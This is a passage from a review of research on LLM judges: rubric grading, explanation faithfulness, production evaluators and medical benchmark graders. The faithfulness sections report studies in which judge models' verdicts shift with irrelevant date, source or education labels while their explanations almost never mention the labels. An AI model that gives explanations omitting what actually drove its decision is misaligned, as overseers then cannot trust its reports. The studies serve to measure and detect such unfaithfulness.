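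*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found much worse results for legal reasoning. Three LLM graders agreed moderately on how comprehensive the reasoning was, with an alpha of 0.41, but their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. The three human annotators barely agreed with each other, with an alpha of 0.09. Even a perfect grader would correlate at only about 0.5 with the average of such noisy scores, so the study can't show how bad the LLM graders were.

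Giving the grader a list of human reasons makes its task easier and reduces the circularity. When Wang and colleagues replaced their matching model with DeepSeek-R1, the judges' scores hardly changed (an R² of 0.983). Two models can still make the same matching errors, so people also need to check a sample of matches.

### Whether writing an explanation improves the verdict

Writing out reasons might lead a judge to a better verdict, but studies disagree about whether it does. In RUBRICEVAL, where judges check single criteria, Pan and colleagues found that explicit reasoning made judges more accurate. PRIMEAPE's judges had to write one or two sentences per criterion before the verdict, and their average macro-F1 rose in one setup and fell in the other:

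| | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve judges | +1.4 | −1.5 |
| Seven judges with reliably readable verdicts | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The 1.4-point gain came from the three judges with the fewest readable verdicts. They gained 7.0 points on average, while the other nine judges lost about half a point. The three judges' share of readable verdicts also rose by 10.9 percentage points, so their improvement was probably due in large part to better formatting.

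A RUBRICEVAL judge decides whether a response meets a stated requirement, which it can check by working through the response. A PRIMEAPE judge compares two responses that annotators often considered equal, and having to write about them may lead it to find some small difference and pick a winner. This would fit the 4.6-point drop on truthfulness with separate calls, since nearly three quarters of those labels are ties. But the drop on safety, which has even more ties, was only 1.7 points, so this can't be the whole explanation.

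RUBRICEVAL may also overstate the benefit, because its labels come from LLMs and could favor judges that reason in a similar way. The benefit depends on the choice of judges too. PRIMEAPE's judges include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason internally before they answer, so a short written explanation adds less.

Results from Ghari and colleagues suggest that the kind of explanation matters. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to predict human ratings and measured the rank correlation with the actual ratings:

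| What the model writes or reads before rating | Summaries | Safety | Book recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.246 | 0.672 | 0.286 |
| Its own step-by-step reasoning | 0.358 | 0.641 | 0.139 |
| Explanations imitating a larger model's | 0.464 | 0.665 | 0.251 |
| The same, refined to help predict the ratings | 0.480 | 0.709 | 0.346 |

Ordinary reasoning helped on summaries but hurt on the other two tasks. Only the refined explanations worked better than no explanation on all three. The refinement rewarded explanations that led the rating model to assign a higher probability to the human rating, whether or not the explanations were true. An explanation can therefore improve a verdict without describing the output's faults well.

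Wang and colleagues instead trained a judge by rewarding it only when its verdict was right and its reasons matched the expert's. The judge scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, about 7 points more than one trained on verdicts alone. This is better evidence that good reasons help, although it comes from training the judge rather than changing its prompt.

Prompting a judge for more careful explanations can also just make it stricter. DeLucia and colleagues added examples, an instruction to look for omissions, and a four-step plan for the explanation to the prompt. With the simplest scale, the share of HealthBench's incomplete answers that Llama 3.3 70B caught increased from 4% to 47%, and its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63. GPT-5 mini's share increased from 39% to 57%, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58, so it flagged more answers without getting better at distinguishing incomplete answers from complete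 ones.

The evidence supports asking a judge for reasons when it doesn't already reason internally and has a definite requirement to check. When a judge chooses between two responses, a short explanation is about as likely to lower its accuracy as to raise it. A developer who wants explanations for human readers should therefore compare the judge's verdicts with and without them on labeled examples.

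## Experiments on whether explanations state what drove the verdict

A judge might prefer one of two answers because of its date, then write that the answer "explains the topic more clearly". That explanation may be convincing and even true, but the date decided the verdict. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by choosing likely words, and people who compare answers usually mention clarity and accuracy. The explanation can therefore sound right without describing the process that produced the verdict. Its persuasiveness doesn't help readers detect the mismatch, since PRIMEAPE's judges defended wrong verdicts about as well as right ones.

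Researchers test faithfulness by adding a cue that shouldn't matter, such as a made-up date. They swap the cue between the responses, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the cue. If the cue changes the verdict but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out at least one cause.

### Verdict shift and cue acknowledgment

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5 (plain-language explanations from Reddit) and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The prompt gave each response an invented date (1950 or 2025) or an invented source (a human, an expert, an LLM or unknown). The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts or their order. The judges returned their choice and a short reason.

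For example, a judge compares ten pairs of responses, with response 1 labeled 2025 and response 2 labeled 1950, and chooses response 1 in seven pairs. With the labels swapped, it chooses response 1 in four. The verdict shift rate is 70% − 40%, or 30 percentage points in favor of the newer label. If one of the judge's 20 explanations mentions a date, the cue acknowledgment rate is 5%.

The study defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculates this difference instead. If four of the ten pairs flipped toward the newer label and one flipped away from it, half of the verdicts would have changed, but the difference would still be 30 points.

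These were the shifts, in percentage points:

| Favored label | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini, ELI5 | Gemini, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| LLM over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A shift of four or five points on 100 pairs could easily be chance, but all 16 shifts go in the expected direction. None of the roughly 3,400 explanations mentioned a label.

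GPT-4o's 30-point shift on ELI5 means that its verdict flipped on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. Without date labels, the judge would have given only one of the two verdicts on each of these pairs, so the labels changed at least one verdict per pair. A judge that always disclosed this influence would therefore have mentioned the date in at least 30 of its 200 explanations, or 15%.

The labels may be partly relevant. A judge that can't check a scientific claim could reasonably give more weight to an expert's answer, or less to an answer from 1950 because it may be out of date. This might justify some of the shift on ELI5, but the explanation should then give the date or the author's expertise as a reason.

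### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are the LitBench results for date and education, where a positive shift favors the story labeled as newer or as the work of an educated author:

| Judge | Date: shift | Date: acknowledged | Education: shift | Education: acknowledged |
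|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdict flipped with the date on at least 71 of 100 pairs of stories, but its explanations never mentioned the date. Qwen mentioned education most often, but its 74-point shift implies that at least 37% of its explanations should have mentioned it.

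On ELI5, Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the labels in their explanations. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, and the date labels shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points, respectively. Qwen also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, but ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Gender labels had no consistent effect, and their shifts of between −6 and +4 points roughly indicate the noise in these measurements.

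The ethnicity result shows that mentioning a cue isn't the same as being influenced by it. The acknowledgment rate covers all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change. Counting mentions only where the label changed the verdict would better test whether explanations state what drove the verdict.

All six judges are old models, but labels also affect newer ones. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its average score by 0.30 points when a label attributed the text to Gemini, and lowered it by 0.34 when the label named another model. Claude Opus 4.7 gave text labeled as its own 0.28 points more, and GPT-5.5 gave text labeled as another model's 0.34 points less. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small preference for human authors over LLMs when only the filename differed, and texts with no informative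 label often scored lower than both. These results concern scores, so they don't show whether newer judges' explanations mention the labels.

### Correct, flipped and meaningless labels

A label could also affect a judge just by being there, whatever it says. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, present a causal framework that helps to separate these effects. They call a judge cue-invariant if its verdict and its explanation both stay the same when the cue changes and the texts don't. They test this under five conditions:

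- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 has the label "LLM" and summary 2 the label of a traditional summarization program.
- **Flip:** the two labels trade places.
- **Placebo:** the labels sound credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the judge gives a verdict with flipped labels, then sees the original ones and can revise it.

In most of the experiments, one LLM wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so even the "truth" labels were partly false. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a plain prompt, they chose summary 1 this often in 1,000 comparisons:

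| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Most of the change between the first two columns came from adding labels at all, although it looks like a strong preference for the "LLM" label. A judge that followed this label should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were flipped, but all five still mostly chose summary 1. Comparing truth with flip, as in the swap tests above, gives a shift of 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and none for the others. Tapwal and colleagues nevertheless describe these judges as strongly anchored to what the labels said.

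The explanations also changed when the verdict stayed the same. The average distance between the blind and labeled explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. These figures are suspiciously high, because distance is calculated as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2. A distance of 0.75 therefore requires a similarity of −0.5, which would be strange for two explanations of the same choice. The experiment would also need a harmless wording change as a comparison, because almost any edit to a prompt can change the text a model writes.

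As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues made the judge write notes on four criteria, with quotations, before giving any preference, and then score the summaries from these notes alone. Gemma then declared a tie in 937 comparisons without labels and 925 with them. Only telling it to consider the four criteria worked much less well, and its ties fell from 840 without labels to 215 with them. In the reveal-after test, the plain judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, while the judges with locked notes changed 5% to 22%.

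A tie was nearly always the right verdict here, so the test doesn't show whether the method preserves real differences in quality. The judge also sees the labels while writing its notes, and they could influence which passages it quotes. When a developer controls the prompt, removing authors, dates and filenames is simpler.

### What an explanation's silence proves

An explanation that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than false. Suppose the label "1950" makes a judge read an answer more critically, and the judge finds a real gap and gives it as the reason for the verdict. The gap is then part of the cause, even though the label led the judge to find it.

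Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found evidence of such indirect effects in models answering multiple-choice questions. They added hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted it at least 80% of the time in their main tests. They then removed the hint from the prompt but kept the reasoning the model had written after seeing it. The hinted answer was still more likely than with the reasoning the model had written without the hint, so the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning it.

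This defense is weaker for the judges in the label-swapping studies. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the written reason couldn't have influenced the choice, though the judge might still have detected a gap internally. When a verdict flips, the two texts haven't changed, so a flaw in one of them can't fully explain both verdicts.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that short explanations have to leave things out. When they sampled 16 responses per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. The test is generous because a model that mentioned the professor only 13% of the time would also reach about 89% in 16 independent attempts, while someone using a judge normally reads one explanation.

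Acknowledgment can be difficult to measure. Zaman and Srivastava used an LLM to detect mentions of the hint, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their main results held when they kept only responses that contained none of the hint's words.

A shift across 100 pairs also doesn't show which verdicts the label caused. Some verdicts flip after any small change to the prompt, and these flips tend to cancel out in the total but not in a single pair. Suppose a judge chooses response 1 in five of ten runs without a label and in eight of ten with one. The label made that choice more likely, but it's impossible to tell which of the eight verdicts would have happened anyway, or which explanations should have mentioned the label.

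### Editing the judge's own checklist

Another way to test whether written reasons affect a verdict is to change the reasons. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models on four tasks. In one task, the model graded chemistry answers by marking six to eight weighted rubric items true or false, then giving a total score. The researchers corrected wrong marks or reversed right ones, returned the edited list to the model, and checked whether the total changed to match.

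Qwen3-32B's score matched its own marks 85% of the time, but it matched them both before and after the edit only 75% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 70% and 64%. The marks influenced these scores but didn't fully determine them. Models relied less on their written steps when they could reach an answer without them. On a fact-checking task, Qwen3-235B's verdict matched its checklist 45% of the time before the edit, but only 10% of the time both before and after.

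Some of these failures may be arithmetic mistakes. Most of the problem disappeared when a program calculated the result from the list. The total then follows from the marks, but an irrelevant label could still have influenced the marks.

### Reading a judge's internal activations

Researchers can also look inside an open model while it judges. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Individual numbers are hard to interpret, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. These entries are called features, and some respond to recognizable things, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A probe is a simple statistical model trained to predict something from activations or features. If it predicts correctly on new examples, the information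 was present in the model.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied both tools to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The judges scored SummEval's 1,600 summaries on four criteria, and the researchers recorded the activations just before each score. They looked for features that were active more often on summaries experts had rated highly, or on those experts had rated poorly. Each criterion had between 42 and 87 such features, and these sets partly overlapped.

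The researchers trained probes on these features with 1,280 expert ratings and tested them on the other 320. The table shows agreement with the experts (Krippendorff's alpha). Because the probes, unlike the judges, had learned from expert ratings, the researchers also trained a model on the same ratings whose only inputs were the probabilities the judge assigned to each score ("refitted output").

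| Criterion and judge | Judge's score | Refitted output | Probe on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, Gemma | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.681 |
| Coherence, Qwen | 0.590 | 0.521 | 0.683 |
| Consistency, Gemma | 0.639 | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Consistency, Qwen | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.694 |
| Fluency, Gemma | −0.419 | 0.380 | 0.558 |
| Fluency, Qwen | −0.106 | 0.392 | 0.600 |
| Relevance, Gemma | 0.480 | 0.411 | 0.538 |
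| Relevance, Qwen | 0.521 | 0.355 | 0.592 |

The probes did better than the judges' own scores in seven of eight cases, though the two gains on relevance were within the margin of error. A judge can therefore give an inaccurate score even when its activations contain the information needed for a more accurate one.

The large improvement for fluency needs caution because refitting the output alone accounts for about 80% of it for Gemma and 70% for Qwen. Much of the problem was therefore how the judges used the scale. Experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, and Gemma gave the same score as the experts only 13% of the time. The rubric told the judges to penalize capitalization errors, and all the summaries were in lowercase, so the judges may have followed the rubric more literally than the experts did.

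The study also doesn't show that the judges used these features to choose their scores, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Haldar and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the features directly and seeing whether the score changes. The features don't yet provide a readable alternative to an explanation, because automatic descriptions of Gemma's features are mostly about numbers, computer code or unrelated topics.

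The judges gave only scores, so the experiment didn't test whether explanations are faithful. To test this, researchers could add a date label, find the features that respond to it, and suppress them while the judge compares two answers. If the verdict returned to what it was without the label, and the original explanation never mentioned the date, they would have direct evidence that the explanation left out a cause of the verdict.

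## Evidence from judges in training and production

A judge's test score is useful to a developer only if it predicts how well the judge will do a job, such as training a model or finding faults in a product. RewardBench 2 scores predicted fairly well which reward models could pick correct answers to checkable questions. Test scores are less predictive in studies of judges that train models on open-ended tasks or monitor real products.

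### Judges that train better models without being more accurate

For *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, researchers at ShanghaiTech University trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, using an LLM judge's verdicts as rewards. The judge checked each response against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met. The researchers varied three things:

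- **Verdict scale:** true or false for each criterion, or a rating from 0 to 10.
- **Order:** the explanation before the verdict, after it, or no explanation.
- **Batching:** one call per criterion, or one call for the whole rubric.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B with each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, and tested the trained models on four sets of questions. This gave 16 comparisons between any two settings. GPT-OSS-120B graded the final answers.

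They also measured the quality of the judges' verdicts directly. They defined accuracy as agreement with reference labels from three larger models (GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2). In addition, they checked whether the explanation supported the verdict, whether five repeated calls agreed, and whether the verdict stayed the same when the prompt asked for stricter or looser standards of evidence.

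Ratings trained a better model than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons. A coin would do at least that well 23% of the time, but the two judges had very different results:

| Judge | Ratings trained a better model | Ratings were more accurate | Ratings produced fewer ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 8 comparisons | 3 of 4 settings | 4 of 4 settings |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 comparisons | 0 of 4 settings | 4 of 4 settings |

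GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings but trained better models with them. The researchers attribute this to ratings producing fewer tied rewards. Suppose six of eight responses to a question receive a reward of 0.8, and the other two receive 0.6 and 0. The six form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so 53.6% of pairs are tied. The training method, GRPO, reinforces responses that score above the group's average, which is 0.675 here. It therefore reinforces all six top responses equally, even if one is much better than the others. If all eight had scored 0.8, the model would have learned nothing from the question.

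Ratings break ties because they allow more possible totals. With three equally weighted criteria, true-or-false verdicts allow four different rewards, while ratings allow 31.

Ties can't be the whole reason, though. Ratings also reduced ties when Qwen2.5-3B was the judge, but the models it trained with ratings were usually slightly worse. When this judge gave its verdict before its explanation instead of after, ties became more common, yet the trained models did better in all eight comparisons. In another setting, removing the explanation raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69%, but the trained model's medical scores hardly changed.

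The drop in accuracy may also be partly due to how the researchers measured it. A true-or-false verdict is scored on whether it matches the majority of the reference models, while a rating loses credit for every point of distance from their average. A judge that gives a 7 when the average is 9 gets 80% credit, even though all the models might have said "true". The same method makes ratings look more repeatable, because two ratings one point apart count as 90% agreement.

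Grading the whole rubric in one call made judges less accurate in 7 of 8 settings, and training with those grades produced a better model in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Qwen2.5-3B became more lenient, much like the judges with multi-rule inconsistency.

A judge's usefulness also depends on the task. When judges picked the best of several finished answers, scores rose by an average of 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 points with 40. But when they scored unfinished answers to decide which ones a model should continue, Llama 3.1 8B's science score fell from 55.1 to between 40.5 and 54.8. The judges had the rubric in both tests, so the gains don't show that they could recognize a good answer without it.

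Most of the gains from training were small, such as an increase from 0.261 to 0.269 on HealthBench. No humans checked the reference labels or the final grades. The trained models were very small by current standards. In a smaller test with a 7-billion-parameter model, ratings did better on three of four question sets. The study is good evidence that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a judge works for training models, but weak evidence that developers should always use ratings.

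### Why most flags can be false

In a product, a judge's job is often to flag bad responses for people to review. Precision is the share of flags that point to real failures:

precision = real failures flagged / all flags

Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags only 1% of good responses. Its balanced accuracy is 94.5%, which would be excellent on most tests. Here is what happens when it checks 10,000 responses:

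| Share of responses that are bad | Real failures flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The judge is equally good in each row. As failures become rarer, it catches fewer of them but wrongly flags about as many good responses. Running many judges makes this worse, because their false alarms add up.

### MagicSchool's 21 evaluators

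MagicSchool sells AI tools for schools, including lesson planners and student chatbots. Its evaluators are LLM judges that each check for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's distress, praising excessively or making a mathematical error. Analysts use the judges' flags to see where the product may need changes, but the judges don't block responses.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false flags overwhelmed these analysts. Over six months, the evaluators reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second LLM judge did not confirm 94% of these failures, though it may have been wrong about some. In one incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy evaluator, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to spend time establishing that the judge, not the product, had changed.

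The team made three kinds of change:

- **Repeated runs.** Many evaluators now run up to five times and raise a flag only if every run finds a failure. The software stops at the first pass, so most responses need only about one run.
- **Choice of judge model.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges most questions of tone and teaching, GPT-5.4 handles most structural and mathematical checks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 runs one cheaper evaluator.
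- **Softer rubrics.** Many rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the response. The old rubric for excessive praise failed any response with three phrases of strong praise close together, even if it also corrected the student's work. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must crowd out the teaching.

The team tested the evaluators on 2,482 invented requests, with responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

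| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The 21 evaluators made about 52,000 checks in this test. The 43 confirmed failures are less than 0.1% of that total, so for half of the flags to be real, false alarms also had to occur in less than 0.1% of checks.

The rise in confirmed failures is surprising, because softer rubrics and repeated runs should only reduce flags. Better judge models may have found failures that the old ones missed, and the team also made some rubrics stricter about particular failures. The earlier audit may also have missed some real failures, because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the flags, whereas people checked all 88 later ones. Even if all 43 failures had been among the original flags, the original precision would have been only 1.1%.

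The final precision is less certain because the paper is inconsistent about the 20 flags for incomplete responses. All 20 are false according to the main text but real according to the caption of the results table. Counting them as real would raise precision to about 72%. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were malformed or cut-off responses. The evaluators for safety, tone, teaching and other content problems found only the other 13, so there is little evidence yet about how well they find subtler faults.

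The biggest risk of reducing flags is missing real failures. To check for this, the team wrote 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 per evaluator. Some evaluators had missed up to a quarter of theirs before the changes, but afterward the evaluators caught all of them. The team rejected one softer safety rubric because it passed a response that ignored a student's distress and answered only the academic question. However, the team kept only obvious failures that several LLM judges had also recognized, so the test doesn't show whether the evaluators catch moderate ones. The team also chose its settings on the same test cases it used to report results, so precision may be lower on new cases.

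The study doesn't show exactly how much each change helped. In an early trial with three evaluators, going from one run to three reduced flags by about 40%. But the flag rate of the reading-level evaluator fell from 11.3% to zero even though it still uses a single run, so the team credits rubric changes with most of the improvement. This fits the earlier finding that a judge tends to repeat its errors from run to run.

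Combining different judge models might help more than rerunning one. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organization, found that it did in a test on 2,904 records of coding sessions, many with deliberately inserted failures. Some models also consistently scored more harshly than others, so a threshold chosen for one judge may trigger too many or too few alerts with another. MagicSchool's team considered using panels of different models but decided they would be too complicated to manage.

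Most laboratory tests would not have revealed MagicSchool's problem, because they include many bad responses and keep the judge model fixed. In production, even a 1% false-alarm rate can send thousands of flags to a few analysts. But production records don't show how many failures the judge passes, because people mostly review what it flags. Real failures were so rare in MagicSchool's traffic that the team had to measure its evaluators on invented cases. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the team keeps the full rubrics secret.

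### How HealthBench validates its grader

Benchmark developers can get the labels that production teams lack. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether responses meet criteria written by physicians. OpenAI validated this grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' on the same responses. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes the comparison set as 29,511 judgments from 3,671 conversations, each labeled by two to five physicians.

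The measure is macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 random examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other, in line with OpenAI's original finding. Two other medical benchmarks, *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026), follow the same method, though *LiveMedBench* used only 50 cases.

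GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more often than they agree with each other, which suggests that it is about as accurate as a single physician. If each physician judges 80% of criteria correctly and their errors are independent, two physicians will agree 68% of the time, because they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. A grader that is also right 80% of the time will agree with a physician equally often, while a perfect grader will agree 80% of the time.

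The comparison also covers only HealthBench's consensus criteria, which are general requirements that several physicians agreed on. Most of the benchmark's criteria apply to a single conversation. *MeditronFO* shows why this matters. It graded gpt-oss-120b's answers with Gemma 4 31B and compared the scores with those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1:

| Part of HealthBench | Change in score with Gemma as grader |
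|---|---|
| Full benchmark | +6.9 points |
| Hard questions | +11.6 points |
| Consensus criteria | −6.4 points |

Gemma was apparently stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria but more lenient elsewhere. Its overall scores were higher than GPT-4.1's, though a developer who checked it only on the consensus criteria would expect them to be too low. The answers came from separate runs, but *MeditronFO* attributes the gap to the grader because the paper's low-effort answers outscored OpenAI's high-effort ones on the full benchmark.

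Newer benchmarks set a pass mark for the grader in advance, but the choice of pass mark can make the test too easy. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, compared nine possible graders with labels from two physicians that were settled by a further review. Its reference line was the physicians' agreement with each other, a balanced F1 score of 0.756, but the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the settled labels. A grader could score 0.80 and pass the reference line while doing worse than both physicians. The physicians have an advantage because their labels helped determine the settled ones, so a fair standard is probably between the reference line and the physicians' scores.

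*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this advantage by comparing each of three senior physicians with a reference based on the other two. But it accepts a grader if the 95% confidence interval for its macro-F1 includes the physicians' average. Testing fewer cases widens the interval, which makes it easier for a poor grader to pass.

A good grader can't correct a bad criterion. HealthBench Professional is a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores on it. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the set's 985 clinical criteria with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 of them (89%) and contradicted 28. Even a perfect grader would reward wrong advice when applying those 28. An LLM did most of the checking, with manual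 verification, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%.

### Criteria that change during grading

Validation is harder when the people who supply the labels haven't decided what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this problem criteria drift. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes code or judge prompts to check them, and keeps the versions that best match the user's grades. Nine developers experienced with LLM products tried it on a model that listed the well-known people and things mentioned in tweets.

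Grading changed the developers' criteria in two ways. Five of the nine developers added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Five also reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, two developers at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One developer gave bad grades to outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

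If a developer's standard changes partway through labeling, the early labels follow a different criterion from the later ones. A judge that applies the final criterion perfectly will disagree with some early labels, and the developer may blame the judge. Regrading the early outputs after each change would fix this. One participant suggested looking at 20 outputs before choosing any criteria.

The developers may also have lowered their standards to suit the model. Accepting "most" instead of "all" could be a sensible correction to a rule that was too strict, or a sign that they had become used to a common mistake, and we can't tell which from the study. The study was also small, with one main task and at most 40 minutes per person, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because new outputs can always raise new questions. Teachers likewise revise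 their grading rubrics when they see common errors in students' work.

MagicSchool had a similar experience. Its team repeatedly changed rubrics after reading flagged responses, and rejected some versions with good numbers because they no longer described the failure properly. This does not replicate the EvalGen result, because MagicSchool's team set out to reduce flags, whereas EvalGen's users changed their minds without being asked to.

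### Google's guidance on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google recommended a three-part audit for LLM judges, according to a trade report by Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*:

1. Run the judge several times on the same output. Large changes in its scores suggest that the rubric is ambiguous.
2. Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
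3. Use several judges, with a separate evaluator for each criterion and at least two different models for each output.

The second step is meant to expose lenient judges, which can look accurate when most outputs are good. Choosing a highly ranked model doesn't solve this. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports that a model's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, doesn't predict how well it detects bad outputs. Developers also need error rates and an estimate of how common failures are in real use.

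Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams notice a decline in judging quality without immediate human review. This works only for errors the models don't share. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

Google's developer guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* includes a reason with each human label. In its example, an expert fails the motto "Experiencing the prehistoric era" for a children's brand called Rawrr! because the motto is too formal and lacks the loud, fun tone the brand asked for. A developer can use these reasons to find out whether a disagreement between the judge and the expert comes from the judge or from an unclear rubric.

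Google's *Build an expert judge* says that 30 labels from a domain expert are far better than 300 from non-experts. It warns that a judge built on one expert's labels will inherit that person's biases, and that two experts can reveal disagreements but not settle them. Thirty good labels may be enough to improve a rubric, but they are too few to measure a judge's error rates. If only three of the 30 outputs are bad, a judge that catches two could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%.
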